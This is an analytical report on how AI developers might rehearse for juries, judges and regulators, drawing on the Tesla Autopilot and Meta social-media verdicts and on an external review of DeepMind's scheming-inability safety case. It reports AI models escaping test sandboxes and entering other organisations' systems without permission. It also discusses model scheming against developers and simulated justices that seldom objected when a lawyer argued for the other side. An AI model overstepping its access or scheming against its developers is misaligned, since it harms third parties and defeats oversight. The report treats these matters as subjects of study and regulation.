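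Angulo and Benavides's family settled with McGee and took Tesla to trial. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla, lists three features that the plaintiffs said the car should have had: software to keep Autopilot off unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The plaintiffs also argued that the name Autopilot encouraged drivers to rely on it too much. McGee's testimony helped them. Condon (2025) reports in *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* that he told the jury, "I trusted the technology too much."

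In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that no car could have prevented the crash in 2019, that the Model S met or exceeded industry standards, and that McGee alone was to blame. The plaintiffs' own experts conceded before the trial that McGee's phone might have distracted him even without Autopilot.

### A third of the fault and most of the bill

The jurors deliberated for about seven hours and found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. The law firm Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* gives the full losses from the verdict form, and Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives Tesla's share of them.

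| | Full amount | Tesla owes |
|---|---|---|
| Death of Naibel Benavides Leon | $59m | $19.5m |
| Injuries to Dillon Angulo | $70m | $23.1m |
| Punitive damages | $200m | $200m |
| Total | $329m | $242.6m |

Blaming the driver worked fairly well for the first two rows. Tesla owes only a third of the compensatory damages, and each further 10 points of fault on McGee would have saved it another $12.9 million. But punitive damages exist to punish a defendant, and the jurors imposed all $200 million on Tesla, which required them to find clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. The court also told them to consider Tesla's financial resources.

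A mock trial that asked jurors only for percentages of fault would have looked like good news for Tesla. Tesla's lawyers would have learned more by giving mock jurors the full verdict form, including the punitive damages question and its instructions. The online experiment on harm caused by AI has the same limitation, because its participants divided fault but never decided whether to punish anyone.

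The outcome also depends on who was harmed. Benavides and Angulo were bystanders, but Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver. In most states, a driver who was 67 percent at fault would collect nothing, so Tesla would have won completely if the claim had been for the driver's own injuries and the jury had divided fault the same way. A chatbot conversation can end with users harming themselves or someone else, so a developer could face both kinds of plaintiff and would need to rehearse the two cases separately.

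Tesla had some reason to trust its defence because it had already won two trials over alleged design flaws, according to Thadani and Siddiqui in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*. It turned down an offer to settle for $60 million. If the only possible outcomes had been a clear win and a loss of $243 million, settling would have been cheaper on average once the chance of losing passed about 25 percent. Three mock juries could not have reliably shown whether Tesla's chance of losing was above or below that figure. Even if it had been 40 percent, three panels that behaved exactly like real juries would all have found for Tesla about 22 percent of the time.

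The size of the award would have been even harder to predict. According to Tesla's motion, Angulo's lawyers asked for $54 million in compensation and the jury gave him $70 million.

### The crash data

Within moments of the crash, the car sent Tesla a "collision snapshot", a record of what its cameras had detected. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, which is standard for Teslas. For years Tesla told the plaintiffs it did not have the data. About two months after the crash, a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data was corrupted.

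By 2024 the plaintiffs were preparing for trial without the snapshot. In a last attempt to find it, their lawyers recovered the computers from the Florida Highway Patrol and hired a hacker known for extracting data from wrecked Teslas. In October he opened a copy of the Autopilot computer's contents on his laptop in a Starbucks near Miami airport, and within minutes he found the key data and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along, although an engineer on the Autopilot team testified that someone at the company had probably deleted the central copy.

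The hacker turned the data into a video, which the plaintiffs played for the jury. It showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian at about 116 feet. Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, argued that the video proved McGee had plenty of time to react, while the plaintiffs' lawyer, Brett Schreiber, argued that it showed the car failing to warn him. At 62 miles per hour a car covers about 91 feet a second, so McGee would have had about 11 seconds if he had been looking up when the junction came into view. The car had less than two seconds between detecting the vehicle and hitting it. Both lawyers could be right, in which case jurors would have to decide how much each failure mattered.

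The jurors also heard how the plaintiffs got the data. Bloom had not found enough evidence that Tesla withheld it on purpose, but she made the company pay the plaintiffs' costs of retrieving it. In its motion, Tesla complained that the plaintiffs' lawyers had still used the episode to suggest a cover-up. It attributed the verdict to this evidence, reports of other accidents, and statements by its chief executive, Elon Musk. Someone familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute had probably had a "significant impact on the verdict".

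This may be true, but it is the losing side's account. The verdict form records percentages and sums of money but not the jurors' reasons. The jurors might have reached the same result because of the 23 strikeouts, or because the car let McGee use Autopilot on a road that the manual warned against.

Neither side could have used the video in a mock trial before October 2024. Smith said of the snapshot, "We didn't think we had it." If that is right, even an honest rehearsal by Tesla would have presented a case about a distracted driver. The mock jurors would not have heard that a hacker found data the company could not, so they could not have warned Tesla about the problem, however well the consultants had recruited them.

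After the data turned up, Tesla could have measured its effect with the kind of randomised experiment Chao and colleagues recommend. One large group would see the case with the dispute over the data, and another would see it without. Tesla could then have learned whether to focus on keeping the dispute out of the trial or on explaining it better. The real trial cannot provide this comparison because all the jurors heard the same evidence.

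For the invented chatbot company, the equivalent of the snapshot would be its record of the conversation before the harm. The company could test whether its staff can retrieve a random sample of old conversations in full. This test costs very little and doesn't need mock jurors. The company should find any gaps before it writes a safety case that relies on these records, and well before a plaintiff's expert finds them.

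### The appeal

In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

Tesla's supporters have focused much of their effort on the punitive damages. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a law firm and policy centre that campaigns for free enterprise, argues that Florida law bars them when a manufacturer complied with industry standards, took steps to reduce risks, or was less at fault than someone else. It relies on *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages on what the foundation calls materially similar facts. The attorneys general of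 Florida, Alabama and Georgia also back Tesla, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

If the judges accept the foundation's argument, meeting industry standards could spare Tesla a punishment that the jury thought it deserved. As in MCI's case, a large award might then fall for a legal reason that mock jurors would have been unlikely to raise. An AI developer could use the same defence only where its industry has comparable standards.

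The judges could also reduce the punitive damages. Florida law generally caps them at three times the compensatory damages, which would mean about $128 million here and a total of $170 million. The foundation argues that the US Constitution allows no more than the amount of the compensatory damages, for a total of about $85 million. Even that is more than the $60 million settlement Tesla refused. To end up below $60 million, Tesla would have to get the punitive damages thrown out, get both awards reduced, or win on liability.

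### K.G.M. v. Meta and Google

The plaintiff in Los Angeles, known as K.G.M. or Kaley, was 20 at the time of the verdict. She said she started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9 or 11 (sources differ). She blamed the two services for her depression and for body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with flaws in one's appearance.

For years, a federal law known as Section 230 had protected technology companies from most lawsuits of this kind, because it does not hold them legally responsible for what their users post. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) explains how Kaley's lawyers got around it. They based their case on the design of the apps rather than on any post, arguing that the companies had built defective products with endless scrolling, constant notifications, autoplaying videos, and filters that alter people's faces. They said these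 features made the apps a "digital casino" and that the companies knew young people were being harmed.

Much of their evidence came from the companies' own files. Meta wrote in one document that to "win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens", although Instagram required its users to be at least 13. Lanier (2026) quoted many more of the trial exhibits to a Senate committee in *Testimony of Rachel Lanier*. In a 2020 email, a Meta employee called the company's position on children under 13 "just indefensible", because it banned them but had no way to enforce the ban. In a 2016 presentation, a YouTube team said it aspired to make an app that was "addictive". Lanier was one of Kaley's lawyers and chose exhibits that helped Kaley's case, so they are not a fair sample of what the companies' employees wrote.

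Some of the documents could have helped either side. In 2020 Meta was deciding whether to bring back filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. A vice president emailed Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to object, and mentioned a daughter who had been hospitalized twice, partly for body dysmorphia. In the same email, the vice president conceded, "There won't be hard data to prove causal harm for many years, if ever." Meta restored the filters. Its lawyers could cite the email as evidence that nobody had proved harm, and Kaley's as evidence that Meta had ignored a warning.

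Meta and Google argued that no scientific proof linked social media to mental illness, and that Kaley's problems had other causes. Her medical records described emotional and physical abuse at home, and her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor. Zuckerberg testified that keeping young users safe had always been a priority.

The trial lasted more than a month. The jurors found for Kaley by 10 votes to 2, one more than the nine California requires in a civil case. They awarded $3 million in compensation and another $3 million in punitive damages, and held Meta 70 percent responsible.

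### Rehearsing the home-life defence

The jurors had to decide whether Kaley's compulsive use of the apps had been a "substantial factor" in her problems, not whether Meta and Google had created them. A juror could therefore believe everything the companies said about her home and still find against them.

A mock trial can easily miss this. Suppose a mock juror thinks the abuse did 70 percent of the damage and the apps did 30 percent. If a consultant asks for the main cause of Kaley's depression, the juror will say her home, and the lawyers may conclude that their defence is working. If the consultant instead reads out the substantial-factor instruction and asks for a verdict, the same juror may well find for Kaley. A company that rehearses this defence should ask both questions. If most mock jurors blame the home but still find for the plaintiff, the defence is persuasive but not enough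 to win.

Mock jurors could also show whether the defence offends people. Some may resent a company that answers a young woman's complaint by bringing up her abuse, while others may think the jury needs to know about it. Any resentment is most likely to show up in the private questionnaires.

The internal documents are harder to rehearse. Tesla said it could not find its crash data, but Meta and Google already had their own emails and presentations. Lanier told the senators that the companies had produced the exhibits only because the law compelled them to. For a mock trial, the company's lawyers would have to predict which of a very large number of documents an opponent would use. They might miss an old chat message that a plaintiff's lawyer would put in the opening statement, or find it and decide it was too unfair or embarrassing to show. Either way, the mock jurors would see a cleaner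 record than the real jury would.

Keene advises leaving out documents that would devastate the opponent, but the company's lawyers should include all those that would devastate the company, as Lender and colleagues suggest for a first round on paper. Whoever plays the opponent should also search the files, because the defence team may no longer notice how some of them read to an outsider.

An AI developer's safety case would face the same problem. If the chatbot company presents its 995 successes, a plaintiff's lawyer will look for a message in which an engineer wrote that the test conversations were nothing like real ones. A rehearsal without that message would test only the evidence the company prefers to show. The message would matter even if no jury saw it, because the engineer might be right about the tests.

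### A verdict as a test for 2,000 other cases

Kaley's case was a bellwether trial, a real trial of one case from a large group, held partly to show how juries might respond to the others. About 2,000 other suits by parents and school districts were waiting. A bellwether verdict normally binds only the parties to that trial, but the parties in the other suits can use it to estimate what their cases are worth.

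A bellwether trial avoids most of the weaknesses of a mock trial. The jurors in Los Angeles heard five weeks of evidence instead of a few hours. They watched Zuckerberg answer questions about his company's documents, and they knew their decision would count. But the company has to pay if it loses, and its embarrassing documents become public while thousands of other plaintiffs are still preparing their cases.

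The verdict also came from a single jury. By the common 5 percent statistical standard, one win for a plaintiff rules out only a win rate below 5 percent in similar cases. The narrow vote is another reason for caution. Suppose 70 percent of people in the jury pool would side with Kaley after hearing the evidence, and nobody changes their mind during deliberation. Only about 49 percent of 12-person juries would then give her the nine votes she needed. Deliberation does change minds, so the real figure could be quite different, but a second jury could plausibly have deadlocked over the same evidence.

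We can infer even less from the award about the other cases. Multiplying $6 million by 2,000 to get $12 billion assumes that every plaintiff would win and had suffered as much as Kaley. A plaintiff with a happier home might win more, because the companies would have no other cause to point to, while one who had used the apps for only a year might lose.

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms. The verdict shows that another jury was willing to rule against Meta on the safety of young users, but it is not a second test of the design theory because the case concerned child predators and a state consumer protection law.

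On June 9, 2026, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to overturn the Los Angeles verdict. She found ample evidence for both the verdict and the punitive damages, according to MLex's *California judge declines to overturn social media addiction verdict* (2026), and ruled that neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment protected the companies. Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026) reports that she also denied the companies a new trial. Her ruling may matter more to the other plaintiffs than the $6 million. Another jury could weigh the evidence differently, but Kuhl's reasoning on Section 230 would apply to any case built on the same theory, unless a higher court disagrees.

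In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) call Meta's August settlement with state attorneys general a landmark. The sum is less certain, but Ramirez puts it at roughly $18 billion for 48 attorneys general in *The Pastor Who Made Meta Pay $18 Billion*, an article in a newsletter for plaintiffs' lawyers. Ramirez also reports that Meta paid $27 million in May to settle the first federal test case.

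Ramirez writes that the Los Angeles jurors made the $18 billion settlement "inevitable". They may have contributed to it, but the attorneys general had their own claims, and the New Mexico verdict was more than 60 times as large as Kaley's. Ramirez also reports that Meta settled eight days into a trial in Oakland at which Zuckerberg was due to testify. Meta could have had several reasons to settle, and nobody can tell what it would have paid if two or three of the Los Angeles jurors had voted the other way.

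### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Lawyers are now using the design theory against AI developers. In November 2025 a group of plaintiffs asked the California courts to handle their suits against OpenAI together, and Rachel Lanier was one of the lawyers on the petition. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing and designed it to make people psychologically dependent. They object to features including its memory for personal details, imitation of human empathy, tendency to agree with users, and constant availability.

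In the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request to coordinate 12 cases, recommended hearing them in San Francisco, and paused them all until the courts assigned a judge. By August, Judge Ethan Schulman had taken over and approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). MLex says the cases allege that ChatGPT guided people to kill or harm themselves, and it lists Microsoft as a defendant alongside OpenAI.

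If one of these cases reaches a jury, the jurors, unlike the participants in the online experiment, will probably hear a lot about how OpenAI tested its product. They may also hear about the user's earlier mental health and family life, as the jurors in Los Angeles did.

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. According to Bernard and Hendrix, their main allegation is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful, particularly to children. The states also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. They cite OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as evidence that OpenAI's AI agents can commit computer crimes. Iowa added a separate claim about how OpenAI tests such agents. Florida had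 filed a similar suit in June, and four more private suits reached the San Francisco court the same day the eight states sued.

The main charge concerns what the company told the public, so a developer could face this charge even if its product is fairly safe. Suppose the chatbot company advertises its product as safe for teenagers because it passed 995 of 1,000 tests, but none of the test conversations imitated a teenager. A state could ask whether the advertisement was misleading without first finding a harmed user. A mock jury could tell the company how ordinary people understand the word "safe" in the advertisement, and the company could then compare that with what its tests measured.

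The eight states have the same lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages. If several of the cases went to trial, different juries would hear similar accusations against the same company, which would reveal far more about how juries differ than one bellwether trial can. But the states' laws differ, judges may decide some of the claims themselves, and OpenAI could settle, as Meta did. Neither MLex in August nor Bernard and Hendrix in October gave a trial date for any of the cases.

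## Mock hearings for judges and regulators

Lawyers who argue before the US Supreme Court rehearse in front of other lawyers who play the justices. Drug companies rehearse in front of doctors and statisticians who play the outside experts advising the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Most people who have been through these rehearsals say they helped, but there is very little other evidence that they do. An AI developer would find a regulator harder to imitate than a judge or jury, because a regulator can demand more data and run its own tests. In the United States, the developer would also have to guess what officials are looking for, because the government has not published its framework for reviewing new models.

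### Moot courts

Judges in an appeals court read written arguments, called briefs, and then question the lawyers, with no witnesses or jury. In the Supreme Court, each side usually gets 30 minutes. A moot court is a practice run of the questioning. Georgetown University's law school has organised moot courts through its Supreme Court Institute since 1999, and Langlois describes the routine in *Dress Rehearsal* (2005).

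Five to seven people play the justices. Most are lawyers who have argued before the Court, professors, or former Supreme Court clerks. The organisers generally avoid specialists in the subject of the case, because the justices are not specialists either. One lawyer in a dispute over file-sharing software asked for professors who knew little about technology. Nina Pillard, who expected her case to be hard to win, asked for a leading conservative thinker to find out which arguments might persuade the justices whose votes she needed. In the American Council on Education's *Prepping for a Supreme Court Hearing Starts at Georgetown*, an advocate suggests recruiting former clerks of the swing justices for the same reason.

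The panel prepares by reading the briefs, the lower court's decision and other material, often hundreds of pages. The moot takes place about a week before the real argument. Richard Lazarus, one of the institute's directors, told Langlois that the lawyer would not be ready if it were held any earlier. If it were held only a day or two before the argument, the panel would go easy on the lawyer, who would have no time to rebuild a broken argument.

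The panel questions the lawyer in role for up to an hour and presses weak answers longer than the justices would. Then everyone drops their roles and spends about another hour discussing which answers failed and what to say instead. Lazarus finds that the best advocates change their arguments the most after a moot.

The lawyers Langlois interviewed were enthusiastic about the mock hearings. A panelist asked Matthew Shors about an effect of his proposed rule that he had never considered, and Justice Antonin Scalia asked him the same thing at the real argument. Caitlin Halligan rewrote her opening around a point that her panel kept returning to, and believed it was what persuaded the Court. But David Porter prepared for questions about where to draw a legal line, and the justices were less interested in that than he had expected.

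A writer on the law school's staff gathered these recollections from a few lawyers, several of whom helped to run the programme. Win rates could not show whether moots help. According to Georgetown Law's *FAQs for Observers*, the institute held 72 moots in the term that began in October 2024 and helped a lawyer in every case the Court heard. The school's *SCI Annual Report October Term 2021* (2022) reports the same complete coverage of the Court's main docket three years earlier. That leaves no unrehearsed cases for comparison, and one side still loses when both rehearse.

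A better test would compare the questions asked at the moot with those the justices later asked. The Court's transcripts are public, but Georgetown keeps its moots confidential. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with language models in place of the human panel. It used 62 cases from the first half of 2024 and eight simulators, each of which could play any of the nine justices.

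On a sample of 30 arguments, five of the eight simulators touched on more than 60 percent of the legal issues raised in the real hearings. The best simulator's questions fully covered 41 percent of the issues, even though each simulator had 27 attempts per argument, three for each justice.

The simulated justices were also too polite. In one test, the lawyer argued for the other side instead of their own client, and the models objected less than 10 percent of the time. The researchers also planted ten kinds of faulty reasoning in the lawyers' answers. The best models caught more than 80 percent of the faults in seven of the ten categories, but all of them did poorly on errors about numbers and sampling. A chatbot company would most need to hear about those errors, because its figure of 995 successes in 1,000 depends on how it chose the test conversations.

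Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether lawyers argued better after practising with a simulator. They also used older models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their method would still be useful to a developer, who could record every question the mock panel asks and then count how many of the regulator's real questions the panel anticipated.

### Mock advisory committees

The FDA can ask an advisory committee for a recommendation before deciding on a new drug or medical device. Most members are outside doctors and scientists, and some represent patients or industry. The company and the FDA's staff each present their analysis at a public meeting, and the members question both. The committee then usually votes on its recommendation, which does not bind the FDA.

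*Preparing for an FDA Advisory Committee Meeting* (Harder and Perry, 2001) describes how companies prepare, usually over six to twelve months. A small team lists the messages it wants to convey and the issues likely to cause trouble, picks three or four speakers, and decides who will answer questions on each issue. It also writes a 20-to-30-page briefing book, which takes at least two months. The team may meet or rehearse two or three times a week, and it keeps a slide ready for every question it can think of.

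The mock committee comes near the end of the preparation. Harder and Perry recommend a panel that mirrors the real one, with scientists, medical experts, a biostatistician, and industry and patient representatives. The panelists get the briefing book no more than two weeks in advance and should be as critical as they can. They comment on the performance only afterwards. An FDA (2006) seminar timeline puts this session about three months before the real meeting.

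3D Communications, a firm that prepares companies for FDA advisory committee meetings, wants each mock panelist to imitate a particular member of the real committee. In its *Running a Realistic Mock FDA Advisory Committee Meeting*, the panelist receives a file on that member's past votes, remarks about similar products, and known interests or biases. The firm also copies the layout of the room, because the speakers will be talking to the backs of some members. Its *Recruiting for a Realistic Mock Advisory Committee Meeting* warns against using experts on the product as panelists, because the real members will not have seen the whole application and someone who helped develop the drug can't easily forget what they know.

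By this stage, a company can change its explanation much more easily than its evidence. Its answers have to rely on data from the original application unless the FDA agrees to accept more, and a new clinical trial could take years. But if a mock panel complains that none of an AI developer's test conversations came from teenagers, the developer could probably run a new test within weeks.

The evidence that mock committees work consists of testimonials and advice from people in the business. One of the more credible testimonials comes from Steven Galson, a former head of the FDA's drug centre, who wrote the foreword to 3D's manual, available from the professional society RAPS. He saw "case after case" of companies that explained their product badly, answered questions without confidence, or claimed more than their data could support. He later used 3D's process at the drug company Amgen and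 recommends it. None of this evidence compares companies that held a mock committee with similar companies that did not. Still, Galson's complaint about unsupported claims suggests how a rehearsal could improve the argument itself, since a good biostatistician on the panel would object to an overstatement before the FDA did.

A mock committee can also leave a company unprepared for what the real committee discusses. After the FDA declined to approve Lykos's MDMA therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder, the company complained that the advisory committee had focused on information that was in neither its application nor the briefing book, according to Citeline's *US FDA Advisory Committee Conduct Could Take Center Stage in Lykos Appeal*. Mock panelists who had read only the briefing book would probably have missed those subjects. A developer could reduce this risk by asking its panelists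 to look up public criticism of the product before the session.

A company that wins over the committee must still satisfy the FDA. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) compared 298 committee votes from 2010 to 2021 with the FDA's later decisions and found that they matched 88 percent of the time. The FDA eventually approved 97 percent of the new drugs that committees had supported, but also approved a third of those they had opposed. For approved drugs, the median time to approval was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one, long enough for new evidence to appear. Six other drugs lost a first vote, won a second, and were then approved.

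The FDA has been using these committees less. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA moves to cut expert panel input on new drugs* reports seven meetings in 2025, compared with 22 in the same period of 2024. In KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*, a senior official named Tidmarsh said the agency would still consult committees on general questions but saw little use for meetings on specific drugs. RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reports that a committee still met in 2026 to vote on treatments for Duchenne muscular dystrophy and melanoma.

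### Retired judges

Trial judges decide a great deal before a jury hears anything, including whether a case can go ahead and which evidence to admit. In Law360's *The Legal Professions' Curious Under-Use Of 2nd Opinions* (2014), Wayne Brazil, a magistrate judge for 25 years, notes that lawyers who must persuade a jury know they can hire jury consultants, but fewer think of hiring a former judge when a judge will decide. A former judge might have warned MCI's lawyers that a single figure for all their client's losses would not survive an appeal.

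Brazil's main advice is that each mock judge should form an opinion of the case in private, and preferably write it down, before hearing what the others think. The lawyers should prepare specific questions about individual issues or pieces of evidence, instead of asking only who would win. To save money, they can send a former judge the papers on one important issue for a small fixed fee. For example, a chatbot company could ask whether a judge would let its expert tell the jury that the product is 99.5 percent safe.

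Brazil works for JAMS, a company that offers such services, and gives no figures on how often former judges predict real rulings. The law firm Perkins Coie sells mock trials before "blindly recruited judges", presumably judges who do not know which side is paying. Its *Litigation Consulting Plan* states that the firm's research has found critical differences between judges and juries, but does not describe them.

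A company usually learns who its judge will be long before the trial, but the jurors are unknown until the court selects them. A rehearsal for a jury therefore needs many mock jurors, so that the company can learn about the whole population the jurors may come from. When the company is preparing for a known judge, one former colleague who has read all of that judge's rulings on expert evidence may be more useful than ten retired judges who have not.

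### Why a regulator is not a slower jury

*Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001) reports that judges and juries in the University of Chicago project agreed in 78 percent of trials. The jury was more lenient than the judge in 19 percent and harsher in only 3 percent. So a lawyer should not assume that a judge would reach the same verdict as a jury that heard the same case.

The judges and juries who agreed 78 percent of the time in the Chicago study had heard the same evidence and answered the same question about one past event. A regulator judges the risk to future users and can look beyond what the company chose to include in its technical file, so it may agree with a jury more or less often.

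Suppose the chatbot company submits its 995 successes. Jurors who wonder how the chatbot treats teenagers can only note that the evidence is missing, while a regulator can request those results and ask follow-up questions. The FDA's reviewers do this with drug companies for months before an advisory committee meets, which is why Harder and Perry tell companies to keep a running list of unresolved issues throughout development.

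The regulator can also test the chatbot itself, which gives it evidence that doesn't depend on how well the company has rehearsed. If it runs 500 conversations and finds 10 failures, the failure rate is 2 percent, compared with 0.5 percent in the company's test. If the chatbot were equally likely to fail in both tests, a result that much worse would occur less than 1 percent of the time. The regulator would reasonably conclude that its conversations were harder than the company's, that the two had tested different systems, or that they had graded the answers differently.

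Regulators also keep old files, so if the company reported 998 successes on the same test a year ago, an official may ask why the chatbot has got worse. The rise from two failures to five could easily be chance, but the company needs an answer ready. Jurors would probably hear only about the version the injured person used.

A mock panel that reads the file once and asks questions for an afternoon prepares the company only for the regulator's first impression. For a more realistic rehearsal, the company would have to let the panel demand data, test the product, and return a few weeks later after reading the replies. The panel would then do much of what an outside expert review does, and would be more likely to find out whether the safety argument is sound.

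### Who now receives AI safety evidence

In the European Union, developers of general-purpose AI models answer to the European Commission, the EU's executive body. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the Commission to evaluate these models, restrict their market access, and fine their providers, The Next Web reported that month. The maximum fine is 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

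The Commission may use these powers first on OpenAI and Anthropic. In the summer of 2026, both companies disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments during evaluations of hacking ability and entered other organisations' systems without permission. In October the Commission asked both for more information, according to Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026). On December 6 the Commission was still assessing their replies and could open formal investigations that month, as Stanciuc reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

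The companies' written answers are safety evidence about how they contain and test their models, so a failure rate for ordinary users would not help much. The companies may also dispute whether the Commission has the power to ask. Constantin explains in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) that some lawyers argue the Act's exemption for research covers this kind of testing. A mock panel for the Commission would need a lawyer who could argue that point and engineers who could judge the containment.

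The American arrangement is less clear. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order for a "voluntary framework" under which developers give the government access to their most capable models before release. That access can begin up to 30 days before release, according to an October 2026 Lawfare analysis. Just Security notes that the order explicitly creates no licensing or preclearance requirement, and argues that courts would quickly block any such requirement without a plausible basis in statute.

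The government nevertheless forced Anthropic on June 12 to pull its two most powerful models from the market, as Lee recounts in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026). According to Lawfare, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what foreigners may obtain, and the models returned on July 1. The Brennan Center (2026) described the episode as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, one of the two models. Two weeks after the withdrawal, OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited group vetted by officials. It added that this should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

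A safety case about how a chatbot treats its users would not have addressed an export control, which governs who may have the model. A company that had rehearsed for months before mock jurors, or even mock safety engineers, could have been as surprised as Anthropic.

### Rehearsing for rules that nobody has published

In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In November The Information reported that officials were still refusing to release information about it. Axios' *AI+ Government* had described the government's approach in June as case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

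People who play Supreme Court justices can read decades of opinions, and those who play FDA advisers can look up past votes. The FDA also gives a company the committee's questions ahead of time, though sometimes by only a few days. Outsiders playing American officials would have to guess which models the framework covers, which dangers matter most, how much evidence is enough, and who makes the final decision. They would also have to guess what happens to a company that fails, since the government could delay a release, limit it to approved customers, or exclude foreigners. The order's emphasis on cybersecurity is a clue to which dangers matter most, but not to where the limit is.

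Small differences in a rule can reverse the result. Suppose a regulator wants the chatbot to mishandle fewer than 1 percent of conversations about self-harm. If the regulator looks only at the observed rate, the company passes with 0.5 percent. If the company must show with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below 1 percent, it fails, because the true rate could be as high as about 1.2 percent. If the regulator allows no failures that put a user in immediate danger, the total doesn't show whether the company passes. If a mock panel guessed the first rule and the regulator applied the second, the company would leave the rehearsal believing its evidence was sufficient when it wasn't.

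The company could give the same file to several panels and have each apply a different rule. If they all accept it, the company has less reason to worry about which rule the officials will apply. If they split, the company knows which detail of the real rule it most needs to find out, and it should ask the officials before paying for another rehearsal. Drug companies already do something similar. Harder and Perry advise them to show the FDA a draft of the briefing book and ask for comments.

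## Outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case

In May 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means pursuing hidden aims against its developers. Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months reviewing it. They found that it did not define severe harm or describe the system it covered, and that its tests were only weak evidence of how the model would behave in real use. A lay panel might have noticed the undefined terms, but probably not most of the problems with the evidence. Even experts miss many flaws. When two reviewers in an older study checked the same safety cases separately, they mostly found different ones.

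### Six reviewers and a public document

The review appeared in April 2026 as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). Its authors come from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London. The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. Between them they knew safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and model testing, but some had never worked on a safety case.

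The reviewers worked from what DeepMind had published. DeepMind clarified the meaning of its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had closer contact with Anthropic when it reviewed that company's risk reports.

DeepMind argued that to cause severe harm, a model would need to act covertly as well as the most skilled humans can, which DeepMind calls stealth, and have at least a basic grasp of its own situation. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on tests of both abilities. With this kind of argument, the developer doesn't have to prove that its model has no hidden aims, which would be much harder.

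Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and wrote down any doubts. The team then checked its scope and logic, sketched the system and the ways it might cause harm, and examined the tests and the research that DeepMind cited. Two reviewers each took half of the argument, looked for flaws in every step, and criticised each other's work. Finally, the team wrote three "counter-cases", which are structured arguments against the safety case. The team used them to challenge the safety case's reliance on test results, its reliance on human oversight, and its lack of evidence about how DeepMind manages safety.

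The reviewers tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the authors' natural bias toward concluding that it was. This is a good way to find faults, but it will turn up some in almost any document. The reviewers also used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and examining safety cases that one of them, Robin Bloomfield, developed with the computer scientist John Rushby. Their conclusion that the method worked well needs confirmation from people who had no part in developing it.

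### The gaps they found

Many of the gaps made it unclear what DeepMind was claiming. The safety case did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to choose their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion or at least 100 deaths from a single incident. It did not specify whether "internal deployment" meant within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees, or whether the "AI model" included the tools and memory it would have when in use. The headline claim was that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned, but most of the text discussed only harm through scheming.

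The reviewers also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro or had written it as research. They judged it by the standards for a release decision. If it was research, some of their complaints are much weaker, such as the complaint that it lacked a hazard log (a list of everything that could go wrong, with causes and consequences). DeepMind may also have such documents but not have published them.

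DeepMind's use of evidence also had gaps. It cited two sources for an expert consensus that a model needs situational awareness to cause severe harm, but one of them also discusses failures that do not require such awareness. In several places DeepMind attached evidence to a claim with no argument connecting them, a fault that Feakins and colleagues found in another AI safety case.

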